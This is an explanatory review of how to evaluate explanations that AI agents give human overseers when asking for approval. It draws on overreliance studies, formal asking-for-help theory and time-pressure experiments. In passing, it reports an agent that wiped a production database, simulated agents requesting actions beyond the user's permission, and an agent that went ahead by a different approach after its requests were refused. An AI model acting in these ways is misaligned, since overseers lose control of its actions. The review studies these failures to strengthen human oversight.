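# Evaluating AI explanations for decisions that are urgent, one-off and never scored

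## What a deference query is and how explanations are usually tested

AI agents are programs, usually built on a language model, that carry out tasks in many steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages for someone. Some steps are hard to undo, and an agent that is unsure about one can stop and ask a person to decide. Suppose a company has set an agent to clean up its customer records. One evening the agent asks the engineer on duty to approve a database migration, which changes how a database stores its contents. It gives three reasons: the old table holds duplicate entries that slow down every search, the new layout removes them, and a trial run on a copy of the data finished without errors. The agent then waits for the engineer to approve or refuse.

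In a *deference query*, an AI system asks a human to decide on or approve an action the system is unsure about. The human who answers is the *overseer*, called the mentor in formal models of asking for help. The *explanation* is whatever the system shows the overseer, beyond its recommendation, to help the overseer decide. In the migration case, the recommendation is to go ahead and the three sentences are the explanation. A log of the agent's earlier steps or a confidence figure would also count as explanation.

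Software developers already see something close to a deference query. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, study runtime permission requests, in which a coding agent asks whether it may run a command, change a file or reach an outside resource. These requests only partly overlap with deference queries, because many tools send them for a whole class of actions, whether or not the agent has any doubt. Developers do seem to want deference queries. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, security-sensitive or production code (code in the live system that customers use), and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. It is my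 fault"), reported that the model Claude Opus 5 had mistaken a production database for a test one and wiped it, and that backups saved only part of the data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automatic check that now replaces most approval prompts in the company's coding agent, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

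### What a good explanation has to achieve

The engineer should approve the migration if it is safe and refuse it if it is not. An explanation is good to the extent that overseers who see it decide better than overseers who do not. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) formalises this by defining an explanation as a signal whose value is the improvement it makes possible on a specified decision. The paper separates three quantities: the best result any decision-maker could reach with the explanation, the part of that potential that the human's own judgment does not already capture, and the behavioural value, which is the causal effect of showing the explanation on what people decide. These quantities can differ widely. For example, "A trial run on a copy finished without errors" is very useful to an ideal reader who checks how old the copy is, but has no behavioural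 value for an engineer who would have approved anyway.

People may like an explanation, trust the system more, feel more confident or agree with the system more often without making better decisions, so measuring these effects does not show whether an explanation improves decisions. In a study of AI support for nurse rosters, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants welcomed the explanations and looked at them, but their acceptance of the recommendations and their confidence did not change significantly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), average confidence rose from 3.61 to 3.81 when explanations were added to the AI's answers, but accuracy did not change. Agreement is also a poor measure, because a person who always agrees with the system accepts its errors too. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to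 Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that ratings of trust do not show whether people rely on an AI system when they should.

### The standard experiment

Most of what researchers know about explanations comes from one kind of study. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is a clear and much-cited example.

The researchers first recruit participants, who usually have no special knowledge of the task. This was true in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, which averaged about 309 participants. Buçinca and colleagues kept data from 199 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online jobs. Each earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and the best performer in each batch got an extra $3.

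Participants then work through a series of similar cases, often 20 to 50, to which the researchers know the answers. This study used 26 cases, two of them for practice, and each was a photograph of a meal. The participant had to pick out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and choose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour.

Each case comes with a recommendation, and the researchers set, or at least know, how often the recommendations are wrong. Buçinca and colleagues simulated a model that was right 75% of the time, so six of the 24 scored cases carried a wrong recommendation, and they chose what kind of mistake it would make. Seven of the 22 reviewed experiments also simulated the AI. Simulation is a sensible way to control the errors, but it limits them to those the researchers thought of.

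The researchers give some participants only the recommendation and others the recommendation with an explanation, or they give different groups different explanations. Participants may see the recommendation at once, or they may decide alone first, then see it and have a chance to revise. Twenty of the 22 reviewed experiments used the decide-then-revise order, which lets researchers record what the person thought beforehand. The researchers then score the decisions against the known answers. The most common score in the review was accuracy, the share of correct final decisions, which 16 experiments reported.

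The same design also works for approvals. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each from a simulated agent, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asked to send a file with an ordinary name that contained raw invoice rows. Participants who saw only a short description of the action approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. Those who saw the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps approved 32.5%. Another group saw the same facts as in the log, combined into one statement of what the action would do, and approved 24.2%. Most of the drop came from having the facts. With 20 people per version, the further gain from arranging them better could be chance.

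### Overreliance rate and weight of advice

Two numbers recur in this literature. The first is the *overreliance rate*, the share of wrong AI recommendations that a person follows. If the AI is wrong in 10 of 40 cases and the participant follows it in 4 of those 10, the overreliance rate is 40%. For approvals, where the implied recommendation is always to go ahead, the rate is the share of harmful requests that people approve. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action separately let through 40.3% of those seven.

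People could bring their overreliance rate to zero by refusing every request, so Hossain and colleagues also report the share of legitimate requests that people approved. That share fell from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the most helpful version.

The overreliance rate also includes some mistakes that people would have made without the AI. Researchers can count more strictly when participants decide first and revise afterwards. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI advice. They counted only cases in which an expert abandoned a correct first judgment for wrong advice, and found a rate of about 7%. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people switched to the AI's answer in 48% of cases when it was right and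 in 34% when it was wrong. These figures cannot be compared with an overreliance rate of 55%, because each is a percentage of a different set of cases.

When people make estimates on a scale, they can follow advice partially, so the usual measure is the *weight of advice*, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the advice.

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

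Suppose the engineer expects the migration to take the database offline for 10 minutes, the agent's estimate is 30, and the engineer settles on 16. The weight of advice is (16 − 10) ÷ (30 − 10) = 0.3. A value of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 1 means they adopted it fully, and a negative value means they moved away from it. The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier work in which people moved about 30% of the way toward the advice on average, and a study of family doctors assessing cancer risk with AI help in which the mean was about 0.54.

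Weight of advice measures how far people move their estimates toward the advice, not whether their estimates improve. Raising an estimate from 10 minutes to 16 makes it more accurate if the outage lasts 25 minutes, but less accurate if it lasts 8.

### How accuracy can stay level while overreliance rises

An explanation that makes people follow the AI more often, whatever the AI recommends, helps them in the cases where it is right and hurts them where it is wrong. In an average over all cases the two effects can cancel. Here is the series of 40 yes-or-no cases again, with invented numbers for a group that gets explanations and a group that does not:

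| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed | 20 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Correct decisions | 20 + 6 = 26 | 23 + 3 = 26 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 65% |
| Overreliance rate | 40% | 70% |

In general, if *w* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, *F* the share of right ones that people follow and *O* the overreliance rate, then for yes-or-no decisions

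accuracy = (1 − *w*) × *F* + *w* × (1 − *O*).

When a quarter of the recommendations are wrong, a one-point rise in *F* offsets a three-point rise in *O*, leaving accuracy unchanged. The rarer the errors, the larger the rise in *O* that a small rise in *F* can offset. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, where half of the requests were harmful, accuracy was 68.3% with the short description and 80.8% with the most helpful version. If only one request in a hundred were harmful and the approval rates stayed the same, accuracy would be about 91% and 86%. The short description would then have the higher accuracy, although people using it would still approve more than twice as many of the harmful requests.

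Buçinca and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people think before they could accept the AI's recommendation, for instance by having them choose first. Accuracy at finding the high-carbohydrate ingredient was almost the same, at 56% with ordinary explanations and 57% with the thinking designs, but overreliance was 64% with ordinary explanations and 48% with the thinking designs. People using the thinking designs must therefore have given fewer correct answers when the AI was right. Working back from the averages, accuracy on those cases was roughly 72% with ordinary explanations and 67% with the thinking designs. Participants with no AI got only 42% right overall, but on the six cases where the AI would have misled them they got 49% right, compared with 8% for people who had the AI and an ordinary explanation. Participants who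 trusted the AI more also tended to overrely on it more in this part of the task.

Some recent studies of explanations in fluent prose point in a similar direction. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations raised reliance largely when the AI was wrong, and that overall accuracy did not meaningfully change. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). The total score therefore improved a little, with no sign that people had become better at telling good advice from bad. However, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found no difference in overreliance between its explanation conditions. Adding explanations therefore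 risks increasing overreliance, and an accuracy figure alone cannot rule this out.

### What the engineer faces that the participant may not

The engineer with the migration request differs from someone sorting pictures of meals in four ways, any of which might change what an explanation does. First, there may be a deadline, so reading the reasons uses up time the engineer needs for checking them. The only timing that Buçinca and colleagues describe is a 30-second wait that slowed some participants down. Second, the engineer makes a single decision and can't learn how far to believe the agent over 24 similar migrations. Third, the stakes are high, because the company could lose its records after a wrong approval, whereas a participant who chose a wrong ingredient lost at most a chance at three dollars. Fourth, there may be no outcome feedback, meaning information after a decision on whether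 it was right. If the engineer refuses, the migration does not run, and nobody finds out whether it would have been safe.

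## Whether real deference queries are rare, urgent, high-stakes and unscored

The claim that deference queries are rare, urgent, high-stakes and unscored is four separate claims, and each needs its own evidence, since a system could ask often with no deadline, or rarely and about trivial matters. Rarity has the most theoretical support. Two lines of mathematical work each prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can ask a human for help can learn to ask less and less often.

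### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that acts, observes the result and receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It starts with many hypotheses about how the world works, called world-models, and updates their probabilities as evidence comes in. To choose an action, it takes the most probable world-models until together they hold a fixed share of its belief, say 95%. It then picks the plan with the highest expected future reward in the worst of those world-models. That expected reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, is the *pessimistic value*. Raising the share to 99% adds less probable world-models and makes the agent more cautious.

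Such an agent would seldom try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter add a mentor who can choose an action on its behalf. At each step the agent decides whether to defer as follows:

1. It draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's policy at random, in proportion to how strongly it believes each.
2. It computes *X*, the value of letting that mentor act in that world.
3. It compares *X* with its own pessimistic value *Y* plus a random positive number *Z*, and defers if *X* > *Y* + *Z*. It also defers whenever *Y* = 0.

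If *Z* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, as in the paper's example, the chance of asking is half the gap between *X* and *Y*. Suppose the agent can count on 0.5 by itself and the sampled mentor would get 0.8. The agent then has a 15% chance of asking.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of asking goes to zero. Roughly, the agent asks when the mentor might do much better, which becomes less likely as the agent learns. The theorem gives no finite bound on how long this takes. The total number of queries could also be unlimited, even though the probability of asking goes to zero.

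### Avoiding catastrophe with few queries

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, start from irreparable harm, which they call catastrophe. At each step the agent sees a situation and either acts or queries the mentor. The payoff of a step is the chance of getting through it without catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs over all *T* steps:

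chance of avoiding catastrophe = μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks that recur can greatly reduce a product, so an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand steps. The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's product. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps with a query to go to zero as *T* grows.

The agent can reuse the mentor's answer from one situation in a similar one, which the paper calls *local generalisation*. Formally, using the mentor's answer for situation *x′* in situation *x* changes the payoff by at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two.

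The first result is that, even with that help, worst-case regret goes to 1 as the query rate goes to zero, meaning that the mentor is sure to avoid catastrophe and the agent is nearly sure to cause it. The proof divides the range of possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other carries a slight risk. An answer in one section gives no information about any other, so the agent has to guess in every section where it has not asked.

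This goes wrong, for example, in a hypothetical run of a million steps with 10,000 sections, 1,000 queries and *L* = 1. The wrong action's risk rises from zero at the edge of a section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, and averages 1 in 40,000, so no single step would look dangerous to an overseer. But at least 9,000 sections never get a query, and the agent guesses wrong on about half of the 900,000 steps in them. Its chance of surviving all 450,000 wrong guesses is about 1 in 77,000.

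The second result is that the problem disappears if the mentor's policy is *learnable*, meaning that it comes from a known class of policies that is not too flexible. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the engineer approves a migration whenever the last backup is less than a certain number of hours old. Such policies have a VC dimension of 1, and a few answers are enough to roughly locate the cut-off. In the worst case above, the right answer flips unpredictably from section to section, and the VC dimension grows without limit. Plaut and colleagues prove that regret and query rate both go to zero if the VC dimension is finite and the situations are not too concentrated in one place. Both also go to zero when an adversary picks the situations, if the class has a finite Littlestone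 dimension, which is a stricter measure.

Their algorithm mostly follows its best guess about the mentor's policy. It queries the mentor at random with a fixed probability, to keep learning, and also when the current situation is far from every situation in which the mentor gave the answer it is about to use. The probability of a random query is *T* to the power −1/(4*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of steps and *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. In a run of a million steps, random queries alone would take up 10% of steps if *n* is 1 and 72% if *n* is 10. If *n* is 10, the rate would fall to 1% only in a run of 10⁸⁴ steps.

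A sequel, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extends the guarantee from avoiding catastrophe to earning nearly as much reward as the mentor in worlds where some moves cannot be undone. Its random queries take up about 3% and 53% of steps in the same two cases. These algorithms are designed for proving theorems, and a practical agent might need far fewer queries. But the query rate is only guaranteed to approach zero in the very long run, and 3% of a million steps is still about 30,000 queries.

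The theory therefore supports the claim that a single agent rarely sends queries late in its run, but it predicts frequent queries at the start. It also counts queries per agent, whereas an overseer may answer queries from many agents. If a thousand agents each send one query every thousand steps, the overseer gets about one query per step.

### Coding agents ask all day

Today's coding agents are far from the long-run limit. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers a period when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, required users to approve each action by default. The agent typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked something or was interrupted. In an interview with Salerno and colleagues, one developer complained of having to click something every 10 seconds.

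Only some of those prompts are deference queries. Stops that the agent initiates are closer to the definition, and they are not rare either. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, Anthropic found that 35% of these stops offered the user a choice between approaches, 13% asked the user to clarify a vague request and 11% asked for approval before acting. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

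Dangerous actions are rare. Of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool, such as running a command) by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. This figure is rough, because Anthropic's own model classified the calls and some of them may have been simulations. Still, it is consistent with users approving 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. For coding agents, then, the rare queries are those where a wrong approval would do real damage, and they arrive among many harmless ones.

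### Who goes without a score

The formal work by Plaut and colleagues seems to give only limited support to the claim that deference queries are unscored, because it assumes that the agent never observes its payoffs and makes no such assumption about the mentor. Their reason is that a payoff is a probability, and in the real world one sees only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. The mentor is a fixed policy that returns an action when queried, so the model doesn't cover what the mentor sees afterwards or whether its answers get better or worse. Some other formal work doesn't share the assumption about the agent. The pessimistic agent of Cohen and Hutter, for example, observes a reward at every step.

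In both models the fixed mentor chooses an action directly, with no recommendation or explanation from the agent, so there is nothing to overrely on. An engineer who approves a migration has to judge someone else's plan. Cohen and Hutter note that this can be difficult for mentors who monitor an agent and step in. Such a mentor may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never have taken that sequence. The guarantees assume an overseer who already answers well, but the purpose of an explanation is to help a real overseer do so.

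In practice, whether overseers get outcome feedback depends on what they decided. Many developers check what an approval led to. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73.9% said they manually review the agent's changes. However, Wu and colleagues point out that some actions, such as reading a file of passwords, may leave no trace in the finished code, and only 20% of their respondents logged or audited what their agents did. A developer may therefore never connect a harm with the approval that allowed it.

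Refusals are even harder to score. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) models an agent that has no mentor and must choose between acting and abstaining. If the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what acting would have brought. Likewise, an engineer who refuses the migration doesn't find out how it would have gone.

Even a visible good outcome is weak evidence about a rare risk. If a migration has a 1% chance of wiping the customer table, approving it will look right 99 times out of 100. So the premise that decisions go unscored holds for refusals and hidden harms, and partly holds for approvals of actions with a small chance of disaster. It fails for the many ordinary approvals whose results appear on screen a minute later.

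### Do the queries pick out high stakes?

Under the rules in the two models, whether the agent asks depends only partly on how much could be lost, though one would expect an agent that guards against catastrophe to ask mainly when the stakes are high.

The pessimistic agent asks when the mentor might achieve much more than the agent can count on. A gap of 0.3 between the two has the same effect whether the mentor would prevent a loss or do a routine job better. The exception is when *Y* = 0, which means that every available plan is worthless in at least one world-model the agent takes seriously. In that case, the agent is certain to ask.

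That condition also underlies the paper's safety theorem. Take any event that has never happened and is not too hard to detect, in a technical sense, such as the loss of the customer table. The agent's collection of world-models includes a copy of the true model in which reward drops to zero forever once the event occurs. Until then, the copy makes the same predictions as the true model, so no evidence can count against it. If the agent is pessimistic enough, the copy stays among the world-models it considers, and any plan that causes the event has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent will then choose another plan, or defer if there is none. Cohen and Hutter show that raising the pessimism can make the probability of the agent causing such an event for the first time arbitrarily small.

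This protects against disasters that nobody thought to describe, but it works by avoiding anything new, and new things are often harmless. For example, the first migration to an improved table layout is as new as the first deletion of all the records.

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues selects even less by stakes, because the agent never sees payoffs and so they cannot influence when it asks. Its random queries fall on safe and dangerous steps alike. Its other queries respond to unfamiliarity, which has some connection with stakes. Under local generalisation, reusing an answer from a similar situation can do only a little harm, whereas reusing one from a very different situation might do a lot. The degree of unfamiliarity therefore limits how bad a mistake can be, but an unfamiliar situation need not be dangerous.

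Designers of working systems can require an agent to ask a human only before more consequential actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform on which AI agents help scientists run large computing jobs. Under its default setting, the agent may edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because such a write could change the agent's own permissions. It must also ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Such rules raise the average stakes of the remaining queries, though submitting a job is far from catastrophic.

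Users sort requests in a similar way. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. The stakes also depend on where the agent works. About a third of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues work on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, and a mistaken approval there could do far more harm than losing an afternoon to repairs. It is therefore fair to call queries high-stakes if someone has filtered them by consequence or if they come from certain workplaces, but not just because an agent asked.

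### Deadlines and the default action

In both models, the agent asks and the mentor answers within the same step, and the world does not change in between. The theory therefore does not support the claim that deference queries are urgent.

Whether a query has a deadline depends on what it costs to wait and on the *default action*, which is what the system does if nobody answers. The system can block, so that silence counts as a refusal, or proceed, so that silence counts as approval. Some invented cases show how much this varies:

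| Request | Cost of waiting | If nobody answers | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a database migration | Searches stay slow | The migration does not run | Until morning, or next week |
| Approve a command in a coding task | The task stands still | The task stands still | As long as the user can spare |
| Delete old logs before a disk fills up | None at first, then an outage | The service goes down | Until the disk is full |
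| Take over the steering of a car | The car travels about 30 metres a second on a motorway | The car continues with a plan it is unsure about | Seconds |

The migration can wait because blocking is safe. Liaw and Plaut make that assumption explicit in their model, where abstaining always yields a reward of zero, while acting yields at most 1 and possibly an unlimited loss. They intend the model partly for the period before help arrives, when an agent may have to keep itself safe. If a safe way to do nothing exists, an agent can wait until the overseer has read the explanation, checked the age of the backup and decided.

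A car in moving traffic has no such option, since stopping in the lane could itself cause a crash. This is awkward for the theory, because Plaut and colleagues' example of a mentor is a driver who can take over in emergencies, and their sequel adds a doctor who takes over from an AI surgeon in tricky situations. In both cases, the time the human needs to understand the situation could decide the outcome, and the models leave it out.

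The default action also determines which mistake a slow reader makes. Imagine an overseer who is still working through a long explanation when the time runs out. If the system blocks, the overseer has in effect refused, perhaps wrongly. If it proceeds, the overseer has in effect approved, and the overreliance rate will count a harmful approval that nobody actually gave. The same explanation could therefore look too cautious in one study and dangerous in another, with no difference in how people read it. (How costly blocking must be before proceeding becomes the better default is a question about stakes.)

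Coding agents mostly stop and wait when they need approval. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, from Anthropic, notes that under the older default of asking before every file write and command, a user could not start a large task and walk away, because the agent would keep stopping for approval. The requests themselves were not urgent and could wait overnight. When developers feel rushed, the pressure comes from their own work. One person Salerno and colleagues interviewed described having three hours to deliver something and not reading anything the agent produced, and another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish.

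Blocking one request does not always stop the agent, either. After another interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee could not tell whether this approach respected the earlier refusals. Leaving a request unanswered is safe only if the agent takes that as a refusal of the goal as well as the particular command.

Urgency also depends partly on design. An agent that checks the disk every day can ask about the old logs a week before they become a problem. A car that can slow down and pull over safely gives its driver more time to respond than one that can only return control to the driver.

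### Which systems meet all four conditions

Coding agents produce most of the available data. They make frequent requests, mostly with modest stakes, and wait for an answer, and the results often appear soon afterwards. The migration request is an exception. It is rare because most requests are harmless, and high-stakes because of what the database holds. It is also unscored if the engineer refuses it. It is urgent only if something outside the request makes it so.

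Deference queries are most likely to be rare, urgent, high-stakes and unscored when an agent has learned enough that it seldom asks, and controls something that keeps changing while it waits for an answer, such as a vehicle, an operation or a computer network under attack. Theory predicts that such an agent's queries will be rare, and the physical situation makes them urgent and high-stakes. Whether they go unscored depends on whether anyone can find out what would have happened under the other choice.

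As automatic checks take over routine approvals, the requests that coding agents send to people should become fewer and, if the checks work, riskier on average. This won't make the requests urgent as long as the agent can safely wait.

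## How time pressure changes the use of AI advice and explanations

Some deference queries come with a deadline, such as a request to take over the steering of a car. The overseer then faces *time pressure*, meaning less time to decide than they would choose to take. Most of the experiments in this section find that people rely more on AI advice when hurried, but a few find no effect or the opposite. The results differ partly because researchers hurry people in different ways.

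### Four ways to hurry someone

With a *hard cut-off*, which the driver faces, people can no longer decide once time runs out, and the default action takes over. With a *visible timer without penalty*, people see a suggested pace but can carry on past it. A *fixed total time* covers a batch of cases or a whole project, so people choose how to divide it, like the developer who told Salerno and colleagues about having three hours to deliver something. A limit can also apply to *one phase* of the decision, either forming a first view or reconsidering it after the advice arrives.

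How much pressure a time limit creates depends on the task. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, note that people with no time limit take about 5 or 6 seconds to judge whether two photographs of strangers show the same person. A ten-second limit would hurry few of them, but it would leave the engineer no time to check anything about the database migration.

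In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 freelance developers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour in total and the other half had four. The offloading score estimates what share of the steps in a job the AI saved. If a job would take 20 steps by hand and takes 11 with the tool, the score is (20 − 11) ÷ 20 = 0.45. The average score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four. Developers with one hour also kept a larger share of AI-written code (0.152 against 0.052), although that difference could be due to chance.

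This suggests that people hand over more work when time is short. But Padmakumar and colleagues expected that effect and took the higher score as a sign that their new measure worked, so the result is weaker evidence than an open test would provide. Handing over work also differs from accepting errors, though developers who handed over more tended to understand their finished code less well.

### Prescribing medicine to aliens

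Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, measured errors directly in two online experiments in which people played a doctor treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own treatment plan, a set of rules leading from symptoms to medicines, sometimes through an intermediate symptom. In one puzzle, brain fog implied low blood pressure, and low blood pressure together with migraine, thirst and bloating called for tranquilizers. Vitamins also fitted the rules but accounted for fewer of the alien's symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a second-best one like the vitamins 0.5, and any other 0.

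The AI recommended the best medicine in 60% of cases, a second-best one in 20% and a wrong one in 20%. Someone who copied every recommendation would have scored 0.70 on average. The explanation named the intermediate symptom behind the recommendation, in this puzzle low blood pressure.

There were four conditions:

- **No AI:** people solved the puzzles alone.
- **Advice first:** the recommendation and explanation appeared together with the puzzle.
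- **Answer first:** people gave an answer alone, then saw the recommendation and explanation and could revise. This is a form of cognitive forcing.
- **Random mix:** each puzzle came in one of these three forms, chosen at random.

To create time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues put two clocks on the screen. One counted down the whole session. The other counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien, turned orange when 10 seconds remained, then turned red and continued into negative numbers. In the answer-first condition, people got another 20 recommended seconds to revise their answer. Exceeding the recommended time had no consequences. People without clocks had equally long sessions and were also told to treat as many aliens as possible, so the two groups differed only in whether they could see the time.

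In the first experiment, 159 people completed four five-minute shifts, alternating between shifts with and without clocks. Swaroop and colleagues counted it as overreliance when someone gave the AI's answer and that answer was wrong or second-best. This measure is slightly broader than the overreliance rate defined earlier. When the advice came first, the rate was 0.51 without clocks and 0.56 with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

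The averages hid a carry-over effect. People who started without clocks behaved differently in their later shift without clocks, because they kept up the hurried pace from the shift with clocks in between. The average for shifts without clocks therefore included people who were still behaving as if hurried.

For the second experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave each of 316 people a single 20-minute session, either with or without clocks. The effect was now much larger:

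| Condition | Accuracy, without → with clocks | Seconds per alien | Overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |
| Random mix | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 0.50 → 0.44 |

When people saw the AI's advice first, they nearly halved their time per alien, to well below the recommended 60 seconds, although they would have lost nothing by taking longer. Their overreliance rose by 18 percentage points, but their accuracy fell by only 3 points. The AI's recommendation was wrong or second-best in 40% of cases, so an 18-point rise in those cases affects about 7 answers in every 100. Copying a second-best recommendation also still earned half a point.

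Hurried people also seemed to gain more from the AI. People shown the advice first scored 11 points more than people with no AI when there was no time pressure, and 23 points more when there was. However, the no-AI group was only about half the size of the others, and in the first experiment its accuracy didn't fall under time pressure (0.58 without it and 0.59 with it). Hurried people with the AI scored 0.74, only 4 points more than they would have scored by copying every recommendation.

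Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing advice first gives the better trade-off between accuracy and time when people are under pressure. That makes sense for a doctor with a full waiting room. In 20 minutes, someone who sees the advice first can get through about 29 aliens, at 41 seconds each, and score about 22 points, compared with about 22 aliens and 17 points for someone who answers first. An overseer with a single query gains nothing by finishing before the deadline. If there is time for the extra 14 seconds that answering first takes, it looks like the better choice for the overseer, with slightly higher accuracy and an overreliance rate of 0.44 instead of 0.59. However, deference queries normally arrive in the advice-first form, because the request includes the agent's proposed action.

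The random mix allowed a test of the *scarcity effect*, people's tendency to rely more on AI advice when they see it less often, which Noti and Chen reported in 2022. Swaroop and colleagues also found this effect when there were no clocks. People in the random mix overrelied more on advice-first puzzles than people who always got advice first, and spent about 60 seconds on those puzzles instead of 76. With clocks, the difference disappeared. Swaroop and colleagues suggest that time pressure had already raised overreliance so much that scarcity could not raise it further.

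The scarcity effect might matter for deference queries that come rarely, but these experiments are a weak test of it because people in the random-mix group still got advice on about two puzzles in three. The group's results also changed between experiments. In the first, it had the highest overreliance under time pressure, at 0.65, but in the second its rate was no higher than the answer-first group's.

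### Pathologists with ten seconds

The alien doctors were members of the public solving an unfamiliar puzzle, and experts might be harder to sway. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts make tumour-cell estimates for 20 images, once alone and once with AI, two weeks apart. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown, after which the interface restricted what the expert could do. The AI was a real cell detector that made substantial errors on about half of the images. It showed an estimate, markings on the cells it had found and example images that explained its reasoning.

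To measure reliance, Rosbach and colleagues used a variant of weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − initial| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

If an expert first estimates 40%, the AI estimates 60% and the expert settles on 50%, reliance is 10 ÷ (10 + 10) = 0.5. Average reliance was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017). Moving up one of the study's four levels of professional experience lowered reliance by about the same amount, 0.06.

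Some of this rise may not be due to the AI. The formula counts every change between the two rounds as a response to advice, including changes the expert would have made anyway. Experts working alone were less accurate with the countdown (off by 15.3 percentage points on average) than without it (13.6). A less accurate first estimate leaves more to correct, even if the expert pays the AI no extra attention.

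Experts abandoned a correct judgment for wrong advice equally often with and without time pressure, in 19 of 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells that a direct DNA sequencing test needs. In those 19 cases per condition, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. With so few cases and a wide spread of errors, that difference could easily be chance.

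An earlier paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports nearly the same reliance figures, 0.49 and 0.55, from 560 assessments. It appears to describe the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation. It adds that the experts felt almost equally confident with and without the countdown (3.63 and 3.65 out of 5). If hurried overseers are like these experts, asking how confident they are would not reveal that they had relied more on the AI.

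Rosbach and colleagues point out that hospital pathologists usually feel rushed because many cases are waiting, not because each case is timed. The countdown in their study may therefore model an urgent deference query better than it models ordinary pathology.

### Results that do not fit

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separately varied how long people had for a first look and for the final decision. People were less likely to follow the AI when they had less time for the final decision. The effect of a shorter first look depended on the task. People tended to stick to their first answers.

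Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, had people screen X-ray images of luggage for either 4.5 or 9 seconds. Some worked alone, some with a highly reliable aid and some with an unreliable one. In the first experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the image, and time pressure harmed performance with or without an aid. In the second, the advice came afterwards, and time pressure harmed only the people working alone.

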